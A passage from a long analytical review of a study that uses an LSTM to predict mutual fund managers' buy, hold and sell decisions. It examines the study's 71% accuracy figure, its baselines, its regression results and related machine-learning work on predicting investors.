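The shortage of data matters more when comparing managers. A fund with 20 stocks provides far fewer labels than one with 100, so its manager may seem harder to predict only because the model was trained on less data.

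### Would a simpler model do as well?

The study compares the LSTM only with the naive rule, which always predicts the fund's most common past action. Reuter's slides include a suggestion from ChatGPT to compare the LSTM with other models, and he saw value in the suggestion.

The simplest serious alternative is a regression. For each stock, it would calculate weighted sums of the 30 inputs and convert them into probabilities of selling, holding and buying. It needs only 62 parameters, and anyone can look at them to see, for instance, whether the manager tends to sell recent winners. It also doesn't need eight-quarter sequences, so the same 20 quarters would provide up to 1,500 labels.

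A regression misses interactions between inputs unless the researcher adds them by hand. For example, a manager might buy cheap stocks only when investors are putting money into the fund. Decision trees find such rules by splitting the data repeatedly, first by whether money came in that quarter and then, if it did, by whether the stock is cheap. Researchers usually combine hundreds of trees to make the predictions more stable. In 2020 Gu, Kelly and Xiu compared methods for predicting stock returns and found that trees and neural networks did best. *Supply Chain Propagation of Textual Signals* (2026) attributes their advantage to interactions that regressions miss. Interactions probably also matter for predicting a manager's trades, although that is a different problem.

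The LSTM's particular advantage is memory, but it's doubtful that this helps much here, because the sequence is only eight steps long and each row already contains up to six past share counts. A regression or a set of trees would get most of the same history from those counts.

If a regression reached 69%, the LSTM's 71% would still be correct, but managers' habits would be simple enough for almost any method to detect. If the regression reached only 58%, the LSTM would be detecting more complicated patterns.

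A related study shows why this comparison matters. Izadifar and Rahmati (2026), in *Institutional Equity Holdings Prediction Using Node Affinities of Dynamic Graphs*, tried to predict how 99 large investment managers would divide their money among 503 stocks in the next quarter. They used filings from 2013 to 2025, with 40 quarters for training, four for validation and four for testing. They scored each model, up to a maximum of 1, on how well it ranked each manager's ten largest holdings. The best neural network scored 0.913, compared with 0.889 for repeating the previous quarter's portfolio. The other four neural networks scored between 0.58 and 0.70.

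Holdings are easier to predict than trades because most of a portfolio stays the same from one quarter to the next. In Cohen and colleagues' task, repeating the last portfolio would mean predicting "hold" for every stock. Still, four complex models performed much worse than a rule that needs no training.

### Learning from many investors at once

A model can learn from many investors' portfolios instead of one fund's history. *Asset Embeddings* (Gabaix, Koijen and colleagues, 2025) does this with the US stock holdings of mutual funds, exchange-traded funds, hedge funds and a few other types of investor from 2005 to 2022. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents something, in this case a company. Training adjusts the numbers so that companies that investors treat alike have similar lists.

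The idea comes from language models, which learn what words mean from the words around them. Gabaix and colleagues treat a portfolio as a sentence and its stocks as words, ordered by the size of the holding. They hide a stock and train the model to guess it from the others. In one example, they hid Zoom, the fourth-largest holding of the ARK Innovation ETF in July 2023.

They compared several methods, including recommender systems like those that suggest films, and BERT, a transformer that Google researchers originally built for text. They tested these methods by holding back 10% of investors and hiding each one's second-largest position. BERT did best by a wide margin. All the embedding methods also beat a set of six standard company characteristics, such as size, profitability and recent returns. Cohen and colleagues' model relies on characteristics of this kind, so adding embeddings might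 improve it.

Pooling investors solves the shortage of data, and a model could make predictions for a new fund without waiting five years. But it may learn what funds of a certain type do and miss what is peculiar to one manager. The test is also different, because guessing a hidden stock means filling a gap in a portfolio at one date, whereas Cohen and colleagues predict what changes next. Gabaix and colleagues note that one could instead train embeddings on changes in shares held, which would bring the two approaches closer.

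### Simulating managers with language models

In *Discussion of Gabaix, Koijen, Richmond, and Yogo (2025) “Asset Embeddings”*, Sangmin Simon Oh (2025) of Columbia Business School suggested going further by giving a large language model written descriptions of an investor and a company, then training it on actual holdings. Such a model might already contain information about supply chains, corporate strategies and investors' philosophies, none of which is among Cohen and colleagues' inputs.

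Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Fund2Persona*, although they rewrote the model's instructions rather than retraining it. They studied 69 active US stock funds, nearly all of them exchange-traded. For each fund, a language model used the prospectus and initial holdings to write a "persona", a description of how the manager invests. Another language model then played the manager and predicted changes in the ten largest holdings. The first model compared these predictions with what the fund had done and revised the persona, also drawing on the manager's comments in shareholder reports. After two rounds, the researchers picked the version that did best on separate validation data and tested it on data from the third quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026.

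The study separates trades from price movements. A holding counts as raised or cut only if its weight ends up at least 0.25 percentage points away from what price changes alone would have produced, so a stock whose weight rises only because its price went up doesn't count as an increase.

| Method | Accuracy | Average score across the three labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict no active change | 41.6% | 0.20 |
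| Language model without a persona | 33.8% | 0.33 |
| Persona of a randomly chosen other fund | 39.3% | 0.36 |
| The fund's own persona | 44.1% | 0.41 |

The fund's own persona beat the rule of always predicting no change by only 2.5 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.25). The comparison is more favourable to the persona on F1, which rewards a method for recognising each label, because a rule that never predicts a trade does badly on that measure. The fund's own persona also beat another fund's by 4.8 points, a statistically significant difference, so it seems to capture something about the individual manager. Another fund's persona was still 5.5 points better than no persona, so about half the benefit may come from knowing how fund managers behave in general.

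Park and colleagues gave the model the actual returns of the fund and its stocks over the test period, along with monthly news summaries, and asked it to work out what the manager had done, so its answers aren't forecasts in the usual sense. Even with this help, it reached only 44%. This result can't be compared directly with the LSTM's 71%, which covers up to 100 positions per fund, uses different labels and comes from different years. To show which method is better, both would have to be run on the same funds and quarters.

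Language models have similar trouble with amateur investors. In *Are LLMs Good Financial User Simulators?*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had them predict the next day's decisions of 80 people trading with pretend money. The models were best at predicting whether a person would trade at all, worse at predicting the mix of buying and selling, and worst at predicting which assets the person would choose. Recent trading history strongly influenced their predictions of whether someone would trade, while predicting the right assets depended much more on what other information they had. The 71% result for Cohen and colleagues' LSTM doesn't involve predicting which new stocks a fund will choose, because the model only has to predict what the fund will do with stocks it already owns.

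## Scoring the predictions: what 71% means

After training the model, Cohen and colleagues compared its predictions with what each fund did in later quarters. Prediction accuracy, the share of decisions the model got right, averaged 71%, against 52% for the naive rule of always predicting the fund's most common past action.

| Accuracy | LSTM | Naive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 71% | 52% |
| Median | 73% | 53% |
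| Standard deviation (typical distance from the mean) | 14 points | 21 points |
| Lowest | 14% | 0% |
| Highest | 100% | 100% |
| Managers below 50% | 11.11% | 44.38% |

The naive rule's accuracy varies so much because it predicts the same action for two years. Suppose a fund spent the training period investing new money, so its most common action was buying. If investors then withdraw money, the fund has to sell a little of everything, and the naive rule gets nearly every stock wrong. The LSTM receives new data each quarter, including how much money investors put in or took out, so it can adjust its predictions.

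The model predicts nearly all of some managers' trades in a given quarter, as Cohen and colleagues write in their abstract, but with more than 53,000 quarterly scores, luck will produce some very high ones. If the model had a 71% chance of being right about each stock, quarterly scores would typically vary by about 6 points for a fund with 60 scored stocks and by about 10 points for a fund with 20. Luck probably matters even more than these figures suggest, because they assume that the model's mistakes are independent, and money flowing in or out of a fund affects many of its stocks at once. One quarter's score is therefore a rough guide to how predictable a manager is.

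The model did best on mid-cap blend funds, which hold medium-sized companies and mix cheap stocks with fast-growing ones. Its average accuracy on these was 75%, only four percentage points above the overall figure. Accuracy was lower and more variable for small-company and specialised funds. Reuter called the differences in accuracy between styles and over time "surprisingly small".

Accuracy rose slightly toward the end of the sample, most clearly after 2016. If funds had started leaving more of their holdings unchanged, the naive rule should have improved too, but it didn't, so the rise probably has another cause.

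### Three ways to state the gain

The improvement from 52% to 71% can sound small or large depending on how one describes it:

- The model is right 19 percentage points more often (71 − 52).
- Its accuracy is 36.5% higher in relative terms (19 / 52). Cohen and colleagues use this figure.
- It removes about 40% of the naive rule's errors (19 / 48), since the error rate falls from 48% to 29%.

All three are correct, but the relative figure depends heavily on the starting point. A 19-point improvement from 20% to 39% would be a relative gain of 95%, although the model would still be wrong most of the time. The same improvement from 80% to 99% would be a relative gain of only 24%, although it would remove nearly all the errors.

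The researchers also report that the difference is highly significant (p < 0.0001), so it's very unlikely to be due to chance. With this much data, though, even a gain of one point might have been significant.

### Doing nothing counts as a decision

Entrepreneur reported that AI can predict "71% of mutual fund trades". The study counts holds as trades, although most people would take a trade to mean buying or selling. The wording comes from the paper, which refers in several places to 71% of managers' "trades" and sometimes adds "buy, hold, and sell" in brackets.

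To see why this matters, take an invented fund with 100 positions that leaves 52 alone in a quarter, adds to 24 and cuts 24. Three very different models could all score 71 on it:

| | Cautious model | Active model | Coin-toss model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds it got right (of 52) | 47 | 40 | 47 |
| Real trades it got right (of 48) | 24 | 31 | 24 |
| **Total right** | **71** | **71** | **71** |
| Real trades it predicted as holds | 21 | 12 | 0 |
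| Real trades it predicted in the wrong direction | 3 | 5 | 24 |
| Holds it predicted as trades | 5 | 12 | 5 |

The cautious model gets half of the real trades right and the active model gets 65%. The coin-toss model identifies every position the manager will change, then chooses between buy and sell at random. It also scores 71%, although it can't predict the direction of trades, which is what the abstract says the study's model predicts.

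If the model got every hold right, its accuracy on real trades would be at its lowest. With $h$ as the share of decisions that are holds, that minimum is:

$$\frac{0.71 - h}{1 - h}$$

When 52% of decisions are holds, the model must get at least 40% of the real trades right. When 60% are holds, the minimum falls to about 28%, and when 71% are holds it falls to zero.

Cohen and colleagues don't report the share of holds. One can't infer it from the naive rule's 52%, because some funds' most common action may be buying or selling. Some holds may also be artifacts of copying old share counts into quarters without a report.

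The researchers included the naive rule to check that the model's gains didn't come only from one action being much more common than the others. This comparison rules out the simplest worry, that the model scores 71% by always predicting "hold". But it doesn't show how much of the 19-point gain comes from recognising holds and how much from recognising trades.

Izadifar and Rahmati describe a similar difficulty in their study of large investment managers, whose positions change so rarely that it is hard for a model to distinguish meaningful changes from routine maintenance. Cohen and colleagues also found that funds that trade more are harder to predict. This could be because holds are easier to predict than trades, though frequent traders may be harder to predict for other reasons too.

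Separate accuracy figures for buys, sells and holds would settle the matter. The researchers must have the data to calculate them, because the model makes a prediction for each stock and they know what each fund did.

Some correct predictions are lucky, and some wrong ones might concern routine decisions that a better model would get right. It is therefore also a mistake to treat the 71% as the routine part of a manager's work and the other 29% as the skilled part. The coin-toss model predicted 24 trades correctly by luck alone, and this reading would count them as routine. Cohen comes close to this mistake in the Bloomberg article that Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished, where he reasons from "If 71% of your decisions can be anticipated by an algorithm" to what those decisions are worth.

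### Accuracy is not the same as precision

Cohen and colleagues call their measure "prediction precision" but mostly describe it as accuracy. These are different measures in machine learning, as Reuter's paid AI reviewing service pointed out.

Accuracy covers all predictions together, while precision covers one kind of prediction at a time. Here are the cautious model's results in full:

| | Predicted sell | Predicted hold | Predicted buy | Total |
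|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund sold | 12 | 10 | 2 | 24 |
| Fund held | 3 | 47 | 2 | 52 |
| Fund bought | 1 | 11 | 12 | 24 |
| **Total** | **16** | **68** | **16** | **100** |

The model predicted 16 buys and 12 of them happened, so its precision for buys is 75%. The fund made 24 buys and the model predicted 12 of them, so its recall for buys is 50%. The model's accuracy is still 71%. Precision would matter most to someone trading on the predictions, because a false one could lose them money, while recall would matter more to someone studying how much of a manager's activity is predictable.

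The confusion over names matters here because the paper's charts use the term "weighted average precision" and Cohen and colleagues don't explain the weights. A standard score has the same name. It averages the precision for each action, weighted by how often the action occurs.

By that measure, the naive rule would score much lower on the invented fund. Because it always predicts "hold", its precision for holds is 52%. It never predicts a buy or a sell, and software usually counts the precision for those as zero. The weighted average is therefore 0.52 × 0.52, or 27%. To score 52%, the rule would need a fund that held 72% of its positions, where its accuracy would be 72%. If the paper used this score, readers would misunderstand both headline numbers.

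It probably didn't, because Cohen and colleagues elsewhere define the measure as the "fraction of correct predictions" and report "52% accuracy" for the naive rule. The weights may instead be the dollar values of the positions. They could also relate to the overlapping test periods, since each quarter falls in up to eight of them and could have a separate prediction from each. If the weights are dollar values, the unweighted share of correct predictions is probably a little above 71%, because the model does worse on a fund's largest positions.

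### Which decisions the score leaves out

The score includes only stocks that a fund held in all eight quarters before the one being predicted. If a manager first buys a company's shares in February 2021, that purchase doesn't count. Neither does any decision about the stock through the end of 2022, even if the manager doubles the position or sells all of it. If the fund holds the stock throughout, the first decision that counts is the one for January to March 2023.

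The score therefore leaves out the choice of new stocks, which is arguably the core of stock picking. It would do so even with the looser version of the mask.

It is also much harder to predict which new stocks a fund will buy. For a stock the fund already owns, there are three possible answers, but a manager looking for new stocks might choose four from a list of 3,000. A company picked at random from that list would have about a 0.1% chance of being one of the four. Accuracy would be a useless measure here, because a model that predicted no purchases would be right about 99.9% of the companies. A better test would count how many of the four appeared among, say, the model's 50 most likely candidates.

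The two-year condition may leave out a large part of some portfolios. The median fund in the sample replaces 46% of its portfolio each year. If it bought only stocks it didn't already own and sold evenly across its holdings, only about 29% of the portfolio (0.54 × 0.54) would be at least two years old. For a fund with the sample's average turnover of 71% a year, the figure would be 8%. The true shares are probably a good deal higher, because funds also trade stocks they already own and hold some stocks for many years. But Cohen and colleagues don't report how many positions or trades they scored.

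The remaining positions are probably easier to predict than the excluded ones. A manager who has owned a company for years has usually settled on roughly how much of it to hold, while one who bought it last quarter may still be building the position or reconsidering it. If the excluded positions are harder to predict, the model's accuracy across all of a fund's decisions would be below 71%, even before counting the choice of new stocks.

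### Comparisons the paper should have made

The naive rule is easy to beat because it makes the same prediction for the whole fund and uses no information from after the training period. A fairer comparison would be a rule that repeats whatever the fund last did with each stock.

Such a rule would probably do well. Sias (2004), in *Institutional Herding*, found that if institutional investors bought a stock one quarter, they tended to buy it again the next. He attributed this partly to investors following each other and partly to their following their own earlier trades. A fund that wants 200,000 more shares of a company might buy 50,000 a quarter to avoid pushing up the price. Repeating the last action would correctly predict three of those four purchases, while the naive rule would predict none of them if the fund usually holds.

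The LSTM receives each stock's past share counts, so it could easily have learned to repeat the last action. If a simple rule that repeats the last action scored 68%, most of the LSTM's gain over the naive rule would come from managers continuing trades they had already begun. If it scored 55%, most of the gain would come from less obvious patterns. Researchers should run this comparison only on funds that report every quarter, because artificial holds would break up runs of purchases and make the simple rule look worse than it is.

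Another useful rule would be to predict, for every stock, the action that the fund took most often in the previous quarter. Comparing the LSTM with this rule would show how much of the LSTM's advantage comes from having recent data. The rule would soon predict sales for the fund that switched from buying to selling when its investors withdrew their money.

Cohen told Bloomberg that human judgement is more systematic than it looks, "but you need flexible enough tools to see that", according to Advisor Perspectives. This may be true. A simple regression with the same inputs would test it, but the paper doesn't report trying a less flexible tool.

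The most useful result for each of these methods would be a nine-cell table like the one for the cautious model, with the fund's actions in the rows and the predictions in the columns. It would show whether the LSTM's advantage comes from predicting holds, spotting trades or getting their direction right. It would also show which mistakes are serious. The 71% figure treats predicting a hold when a manager adds 2% to a position the same as predicting a sale when the manager buys, although the first error is small and the second is large.

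### Predicting a trade and copying it

Reuter's main reservation about the 71% is that predicting whether a manager will buy, hold or sell is a "not entirely satisfying first step" towards predicting "how much and when". Cohen and colleagues make the stronger claim in their abstract that managers' actions can be mimicked "in the absence of these individuals".

Someone who copies a manager's trades can get every direction right and still earn much less, because the size of each trade matters too. Suppose a manager puts $9 million into one stock and $1 million into another. The first rises by 20% and the second falls by 10%, so the manager gains $1.7 million. A copier who knew only that both were buys might put $5 million into each and gain $0.5 million, less than a third of the manager's profit.

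Timing can matter just as much. If the manager buys a stock at $50 in early April and it later reaches $70, the gain is 40%. A copier who buys it at $65 in late June gains about 8%.

The test still depended on the managers, because before each new quarter the model received the share counts they had just chosen. If the model replaced a manager, it would soon have to work from share counts based on its own predictions, which don't include trade sizes.

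If the model had an independent 71% chance of being right about a stock each quarter, it would be right four quarters in a row only about 25% of the time. The real figure would be higher if some stocks were easy to predict every time. Both figures assume the model gets fresh data each quarter.

Predicting sizes is difficult. Scholl, Mahfouz and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Manage Investment Portfolios beyond Simple Utility Functions*, modelled the percentage of a portfolio that a fund puts into each stock. They used data on 1,436 US stock funds and tested their model on the years 2020 to 2024. It consists of one neural network that generates portfolios and another that learns to distinguish them from real ones. They compared it with a "zero-trade" rule, which assumes that the fund keeps its previous weights:

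| Error (lower is better) | Full model | Zero-trade rule |
|---|---|---|
| How easily a network could distinguish the portfolios from real ones | 0.061 | 0.063 |
| Number of stocks held | 15 | 23 |
| Amount of trading | 0.545 | 0.172 |

The model was better at matching the number of stocks, but its portfolios were barely more realistic than those from the zero-trade rule, which assumes funds don't trade at all. Its error on how much funds traded was about three times the rule's. Scholl and colleagues wanted to create realistic investors for market simulations, not to forecast each trade as accurately as possible. Even so, their results suggest that a model can produce a roughly accurate portfolio without predicting the trades correctly.

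Someone could come close to a fund's portfolio without a neural network by copying its latest published holdings, which include any new stocks the manager had bought by then. To justify the claim that managers can be "mimicked", the LSTM would have to match the fund more closely than that copy does. Cohen and colleagues could test this by choosing a rule for the size of each predicted trade, such as the fund's usual change, and comparing the resulting portfolio over several years with both the real fund and a copy of its published holdings. They don't report doing so.

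At his lecture in Singapore, Cohen argued that if part of a manager's behaviour can be "mimicked at low cost", it should be "compensated accordingly". The 71% figure supports a weaker claim, that a model can often predict what a manager will do with long-held stocks. Cohen and colleagues can rank managers by predictability and compare their returns without knowing the size of any trade, and a fund company could use the predictions to spot decisions unusual for a particular manager. Replacing the manager would also require predicting trade sizes, which the researchers plan to work on next, according to Advisor Perspectives.

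## Explaining why some managers and stocks are easier to predict

The model predicts some managers much better than others. To find out what goes with high or low accuracy, Cohen and colleagues ran a series of regressions, each relating a fund's accuracy to one trait, such as the length of its managers' tenure:

$$\text{accuracy}_{it} = \beta \times \text{trait}_{it} + f_i + q_t + \text{error}_{it}$$

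Here $i$ is the fund and $t$ is the quarter. The fund effect $f_i$ accounts for whatever makes a fund permanently easier or harder to predict than others. The quarter effect $q_t$ accounts for anything that affected all funds at once, such as the 2008 financial crisis. The regression therefore compares each fund with itself over time. The coefficient $\beta$ is how much accuracy tends to differ when the trait is one unit above the fund's usual level, whether or not the trait causes the difference.

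### Managers and funds

The paper's coefficients are small numbers in awkward units. Here they are as percentage points of accuracy:

| Trait | Difference in the trait | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Managers' average tenure | 10 years longer | +2.4 |
| Managers' own money in the fund, on average | $1 million more | −3.0 |
| Funds that each manager runs | 10 more | +0.7 |
| Investment styles that each manager covers | 1 more | +0.2 |
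| Team size | 1 more manager | −0.1 |
| Funds in the same category | 100 more | −1.0 |
| Other funds at the same company | 10 more | −2.3 |
| Yearly turnover | Up from 50% to 150% | −1.5 |
| Management fee | 0.25 percentage points higher | −0.2 |
| Age of the fund | 10 years older | +5.2 |
| Open to new investors | Open instead of closed | −0.6 |
| Restrictions on selling, such as redemption fees | Present instead of absent | +5.8 |

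All of these are statistically significant, but the paper rounds its coefficients to four decimal places, so the smallest are imprecise. The effect of 100 more competitors could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 points.

A $1 million difference in a manager's stake is also large. Khorana, Servaes and Wedge studied 1,406 funds at the end of 2004, when data on stakes were new. According to a summary by the investment research site CXO Advisory, only 43% of managers had any money in their own fund, and the average stake was $97,000. The average in Cohen and colleagues' sample is $794,000, perhaps because it includes more recent years and leaves out managers with short tenures.

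The 5.8-point estimate for selling restrictions is based on very few funds. Fewer than 1% of the quarterly observations involve such restrictions, and because the regression compares each fund with itself over time, the estimate depends on the even smaller number of funds that introduced or dropped them during the sample.

Cohen and colleagues found no significant link between accuracy and a fund's total expense ratio, and concluded that only the management fee matters. But the two coefficients aren't far apart (−0.0078 for the fee and −0.0046 for total expenses), and each has a margin of error of about ±0.006. Cohen and colleagues don't report a test of whether the two differ.

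### Large funds and large companies

Accuracy also falls as a fund's assets grow, but the model does better on "large-cap" funds than on "small-cap" ones. Both can be true because "large-cap" refers to the size of the companies a fund buys, not the size of the fund. A fund with $50 million can be a large-cap fund if it owns Apple and Microsoft.

The result about assets comes from tracking the same fund as it grows or shrinks, while the result about large-cap funds comes from comparing different funds.

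The researchers found that trades in larger companies are slightly harder to predict than trades in smaller ones. They suggest this is because large companies are often a fund's largest positions, which the model predicts worst.

### Stocks

The biggest difference in accuracy in the analysis is between a fund's largest holding and its hundredth. Accuracy rises by 0.2 points with each step down the ranking, or about 20 points in total. Cohen and colleagues suggest that managers adjust small positions in fewer ways because these contribute less to the fund's return.

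Some of the gap may be unrelated to how managers treat their positions. Low-ranked positions come more from broad funds, since only a fund with at least 100 stocks has a hundredth-largest holding, and the tables list no fund effects for these regressions. If broad funds are easier to predict than concentrated ones, low-ranked positions will look easier too. The ranking is also by market value, so any rows that record a holding of $0 go to the bottom. If the regression includes those rows, many trivially easy "holds" count as small positions.

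The other stock traits matter much less. For an increase of one standard deviation in each:

- a company's book value relative to its market value, which is high for value stocks, goes with 1.6 points more accuracy
- payouts to shareholders relative to market value go with 1.3 points more
- debt relative to market value goes with 0.8 points more
- research spending relative to sales goes with 0.3 points less
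- earnings above analysts' forecasts go with 0.2 points less.

Stocks held by more funds are harder to predict, by about 2 points for every 100 additional funds. Returns over the past six or twelve months make no detectable difference, though stocks that fell in the past month are slightly easier to predict. Cohen and colleagues think the model does better on stable, mature companies because those companies are more predictable.

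They also write that earnings surprises make trading harder to predict. But their measure is positive when earnings beat the forecast and negative when earnings fall short, so the coefficient means that good surprises go with lower accuracy and bad ones with higher accuracy. The same problem affects their claim that both large inflows and large outflows of investors' money make a fund less predictable. They used net flows, so a negative coefficient implies that outflows make a fund easier to predict. To test the claim, they would have to use the size of the flow regardless of direction.

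The link between prediction accuracy and asset turnover, a company's sales divided by its assets, seems to come from a few bad data points. It is statistically one of the strongest links for any stock trait (t = 67), although its coefficient is zero to four decimal places. The median company in the sample has a ratio of 0.69, but the highest ratio is about 460,000, and a handful of values like that can determine the whole estimate.

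It is also unclear what the stock regressions measure. In the regression on managers' average tenure, the constant and the typical tenure together imply an accuracy of about 68%, close to the actual average of 71%. The same calculation for the ranking of positions gives minus 23%, but a share of correct predictions can't be negative. Cohen and colleagues may have rescaled accuracy before running these regressions, in which case "20 points" is in the wrong units. Or the constant may refer to a single baseline company and quarter, which would be harmless.

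The second explanation would fit the paper's text, which describes removing both company and quarter effects, but the tables list only quarter effects. If company effects were removed, the value result would mean that a company's stock becomes easier to predict when it gets cheaper; if they weren't, it would mean that cheap stocks are easier to predict than expensive ones.

### How much the traits explain

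At the NBER conference, Reuter tried to work out whether the effects were large enough to matter. He multiplied each coefficient by the trait's standard deviation, the usual way to turn a coefficient into the effect of a typical difference:

| Trait | Coefficient | Standard deviation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers' own money (in $10,000s) | −0.0003 | 75.08 | −0.0225 |
| Number of managers | −0.0014 | 2.81 | −0.0039 |
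| Fund assets (in $ millions) | −2.1384 | 1,391.91 | −2,976 |
| Fund flows | −4.5290 | 108.74 | −492 |

The first two products are 2.3 and 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. Luck moves a single fund's quarterly score by far more than 0.4 points, so an effect that small shows up only in the average of tens of thousands of scores.

The last two estimates make no sense, because accuracy can't fall by more than 100 percentage points and −2,976 would mean a fall of almost 300,000. Reuter wrote that he had "no idea" what to make of these estimates and asked the researchers to state how they had scaled their variables. The February paper still doesn't make this clear, since it describes flows as millions of dollars in one place and as a fraction of the fund's assets in another. If they were a fraction, an inflow of 10% would lower accuracy by 45 points, which is hard to believe.

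A possible explanation is that both variables were entered in the regression in trillions of dollars. An extra $1.4 billion in assets would then be associated with accuracy 0.3 points lower, and an extra $109 million in flows with accuracy 0.05 points lower. Effects of that size would be consistent with the other results, but this explanation is a guess. Until the researchers confirm the units, readers can use the direction of these two effects but not their size.

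Reuter also pointed out that even his small numbers are too big, because the standard deviations in the paper cover all funds and quarters, while the regressions use only changes within a fund, which are usually much smaller. For example, teams of three and six managers are both common, but few funds go from one to the other.

This mistake is widespread in finance research. *Economic Magnitudes Within Reason* (Liu and Winegar, 2023) gives the example of a regression that compares each company with itself over time to see how size affects the chief executive's pay. One standard deviation across all companies is a tenfold increase in assets, which hardly any company experiences. Liu and Winegar recalculated the effects reported in 14 published papers, and in half of them the figure was more than 50% too large.

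The regressions also reveal little about why one fund is more predictable than another. The six that use the full sample, including those for tenure, team size and fund age, each explain 67.3% of the variation in accuracy. Because the figure is the same whichever trait is included, the traits themselves probably add almost nothing. Nearly all of the 67.3% must come from the fund effects, since average accuracy changes little over time. Some funds are consistently easier to predict than others, but the regressions remove those lasting differences before estimating any trait's relationship with accuracy.

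Reuter suggested replacing the fund effects with an effect for each investment style in each quarter. That would compare funds of the same style at the same time, which is closer to what an investor choosing between two funds would want to know.

The results may also be less statistically significant than reported. For the fund traits, Cohen and colleagues' margins of error allow for events that affect many funds in the same quarter, but not for the relationship between a fund's scores from one quarter to the next. Those scores are bound to be related because neighbouring test windows share almost all their data. For the manager traits, the paper's text and table give different methods for calculating the margins of error.

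### Age and calendar time

The most statistically significant of the fund and manager traits is a fund's age, with a t-statistic of 61. It is also the result to trust least, because a fund's age is just the current quarter minus the quarter in which it opened, $b_i$:

$$\beta \times \text{age}_{it} = \beta \times (t - b_i) = \beta t - \beta b_i$$

The quarter effects can absorb the first term, which is the same for every fund in a given quarter, and the fund effects can absorb the second, which never changes for a given fund. Any value of $\beta$ therefore fits the data equally well, as long as the quarter and fund effects adjust.

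Suppose one fund opened in 2000 and another in 2005, and the model's accuracy on both rises by 5 points between 2010 and 2020. Both funds aged ten years and went through the same changes in markets and technology, so it is impossible to tell from their records which of these raised the model's accuracy.

Statistical software normally drops a variable like this or warns the user. Cohen and colleagues still got an estimate, which suggests that their age variable has gaps or rounding, or that they removed year effects instead of quarter effects, as the text says in places. If they removed year effects, the estimate would come only from differences between quarters of the same year, which isn't what most people mean by a fund getting older.

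Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2014), in *Scale and Skill in Active Management*, show how easily changes over time can be mistaken for effects of a fund's age. They compared each US stock fund with itself over time and found that returns relative to a benchmark, before fees, fell by about 0.15 percentage points for each year of a fund's life. But the active fund industry was growing over the same period, which made it harder for any fund to outperform. Once they took the industry's size into account, the decline disappeared. They could separate age from time because they measured the industry's size directly instead of giving every period its own effect.

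The tenure estimate has a milder version of the problem. A manager who stays gains one quarter of tenure per quarter, so the estimate has to come from funds whose teams changed. A new manager may also bring a new strategy, and the model would then be predicting one manager's trades from another's habits. That could produce the tenure result even if experience has no effect on how predictable managers are.

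### Traits that funds and managers choose

Reuter called the results for fund size, team size, tenure and ownership plausible, but objected that fund size and team structure depend on other characteristics of the fund. Money tends to flow to funds that have done well, and a company may add managers to a fund because the fund has grown. If that fund's trades also become harder to predict, the extra managers may not be the reason.

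Pastor and colleagues make the same point about size and returns. Better managers may attract more money, and larger funds may be able to hire better managers. Fund effects correct for this only if a fund's skill stays constant, which is doubtful when its managers change.

A manager's stake in the fund is also related to other traits. According to CXO Advisory, Khorana and colleagues found that managers tended to own more of funds that had performed well, were small and belonged to small fund companies. Cohen and colleagues find that several of these traits are related to prediction accuracy, but they test each one separately. Including the stake and the other traits in one regression would at least show whether the stake still matters among funds of similar size and past performance.

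### Incentives, habit or fewer holds

Cohen and colleagues explain most of their results by how managers behave. Managers with more of their own money at stake make more active decisions, those with long careers settle into habits, and those who run many funds standardise because they have less time for each. These explanations fit the paper's theory, in which effort makes trading less predictable, but the regressions don't measure effort, habit or time.

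Some of these explanations could as easily support the opposite prediction. In the theory, managers early in their careers trade less predictably because they have a reputation to build. Pastor and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Chevalier and Ellison in which younger managers held more conventional portfolios, since they were more likely to be fired for poor results. A conventional portfolio can still involve unpredictable trades, but worry about their careers could plausibly make managers either more or less predictable.

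A simpler explanation for the link between turnover and predictability is that holds may be easier to predict than trades, so the model is less accurate for managers who trade more. Suppose it correctly predicts 85% of holds and 50% of buys and sells for every manager. Its accuracy would be 71% for a fund that leaves 60% of its positions unchanged (0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 50) and 64% for one that leaves 40% unchanged.

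The same arithmetic could explain other results. Managers may adjust their largest positions more often than their smallest, and long-serving managers may trade less than new ones. The results for research-heavy companies and earnings surprises could also reflect the model's inputs, which include no news. If a company announces unexpectedly good results in May and a manager buys more shares, the model can't use the announcement to predict the purchase, even if the manager routinely reacts that way.

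Unpredictable trading may not always reflect effort. Cohen and colleagues themselves suggest that money flowing in and out of a fund forces managers to make irregular trades that don't quite fit their strategy. Reuter, citing earlier research, thought volatile flows might instead make trading more predictable. Predictable trades can also be useful. According to Advisor Perspectives, Cohen said some of them help manage cash, adjust risk or rebalance the portfolio.

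Repeating the regressions with only the positions that managers changed would stop frequent holds from making a manager easier to predict. If long-serving managers' purchases and sales are still easier to predict, habit becomes a more convincing explanation. If the difference disappears, those managers are easier to predict mainly because they trade less.

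## Testing whether hard-to-predict managers and stocks earn more

A manager may be hard to predict because of skill, carelessness or an unusual style, so prediction accuracy is of little use to an investor unless it is correlated with returns. Cohen and colleagues tested for this correlation by comparing whole funds, then stocks within each fund, then stocks across all funds.

### Ranking the funds

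Each quarter they ranked the funds by the model's accuracy and divided the ranking into five equal groups, called quintiles. Q1 is the fifth of funds that the model predicted worst, and Q5 is the fifth that it predicted best. With about 480 funds in an average quarter, each group has about 96. The researchers followed each group for up to four quarters and subtracted the average return of all funds in the same Morningstar category:

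| Percentage points ahead of peers | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q1 minus Q5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one quarter | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.06 | −0.04 | −0.09 | 0.23 |
| After two quarters | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.05 | −0.22 | 0.47 |
| After three quarters | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.17 | −0.02 | −0.31 | 0.64 |
| After four quarters | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.06 | −0.42 | 0.79 |

On $10,000 held for a year, the Q1 funds earned $36 more than the average fund in their category and the Q5 funds earned $42 less. The $79 gap is almost the same as the sample's average management fee (0.78%, or $78) and well below the average expense ratio, which covers all running costs (1.26%, or $126). The Q1 funds' $36 advantage is less than half the average management fee, though Cohen and colleagues write in their abstract that less predictable managers "strongly outperform their peers".

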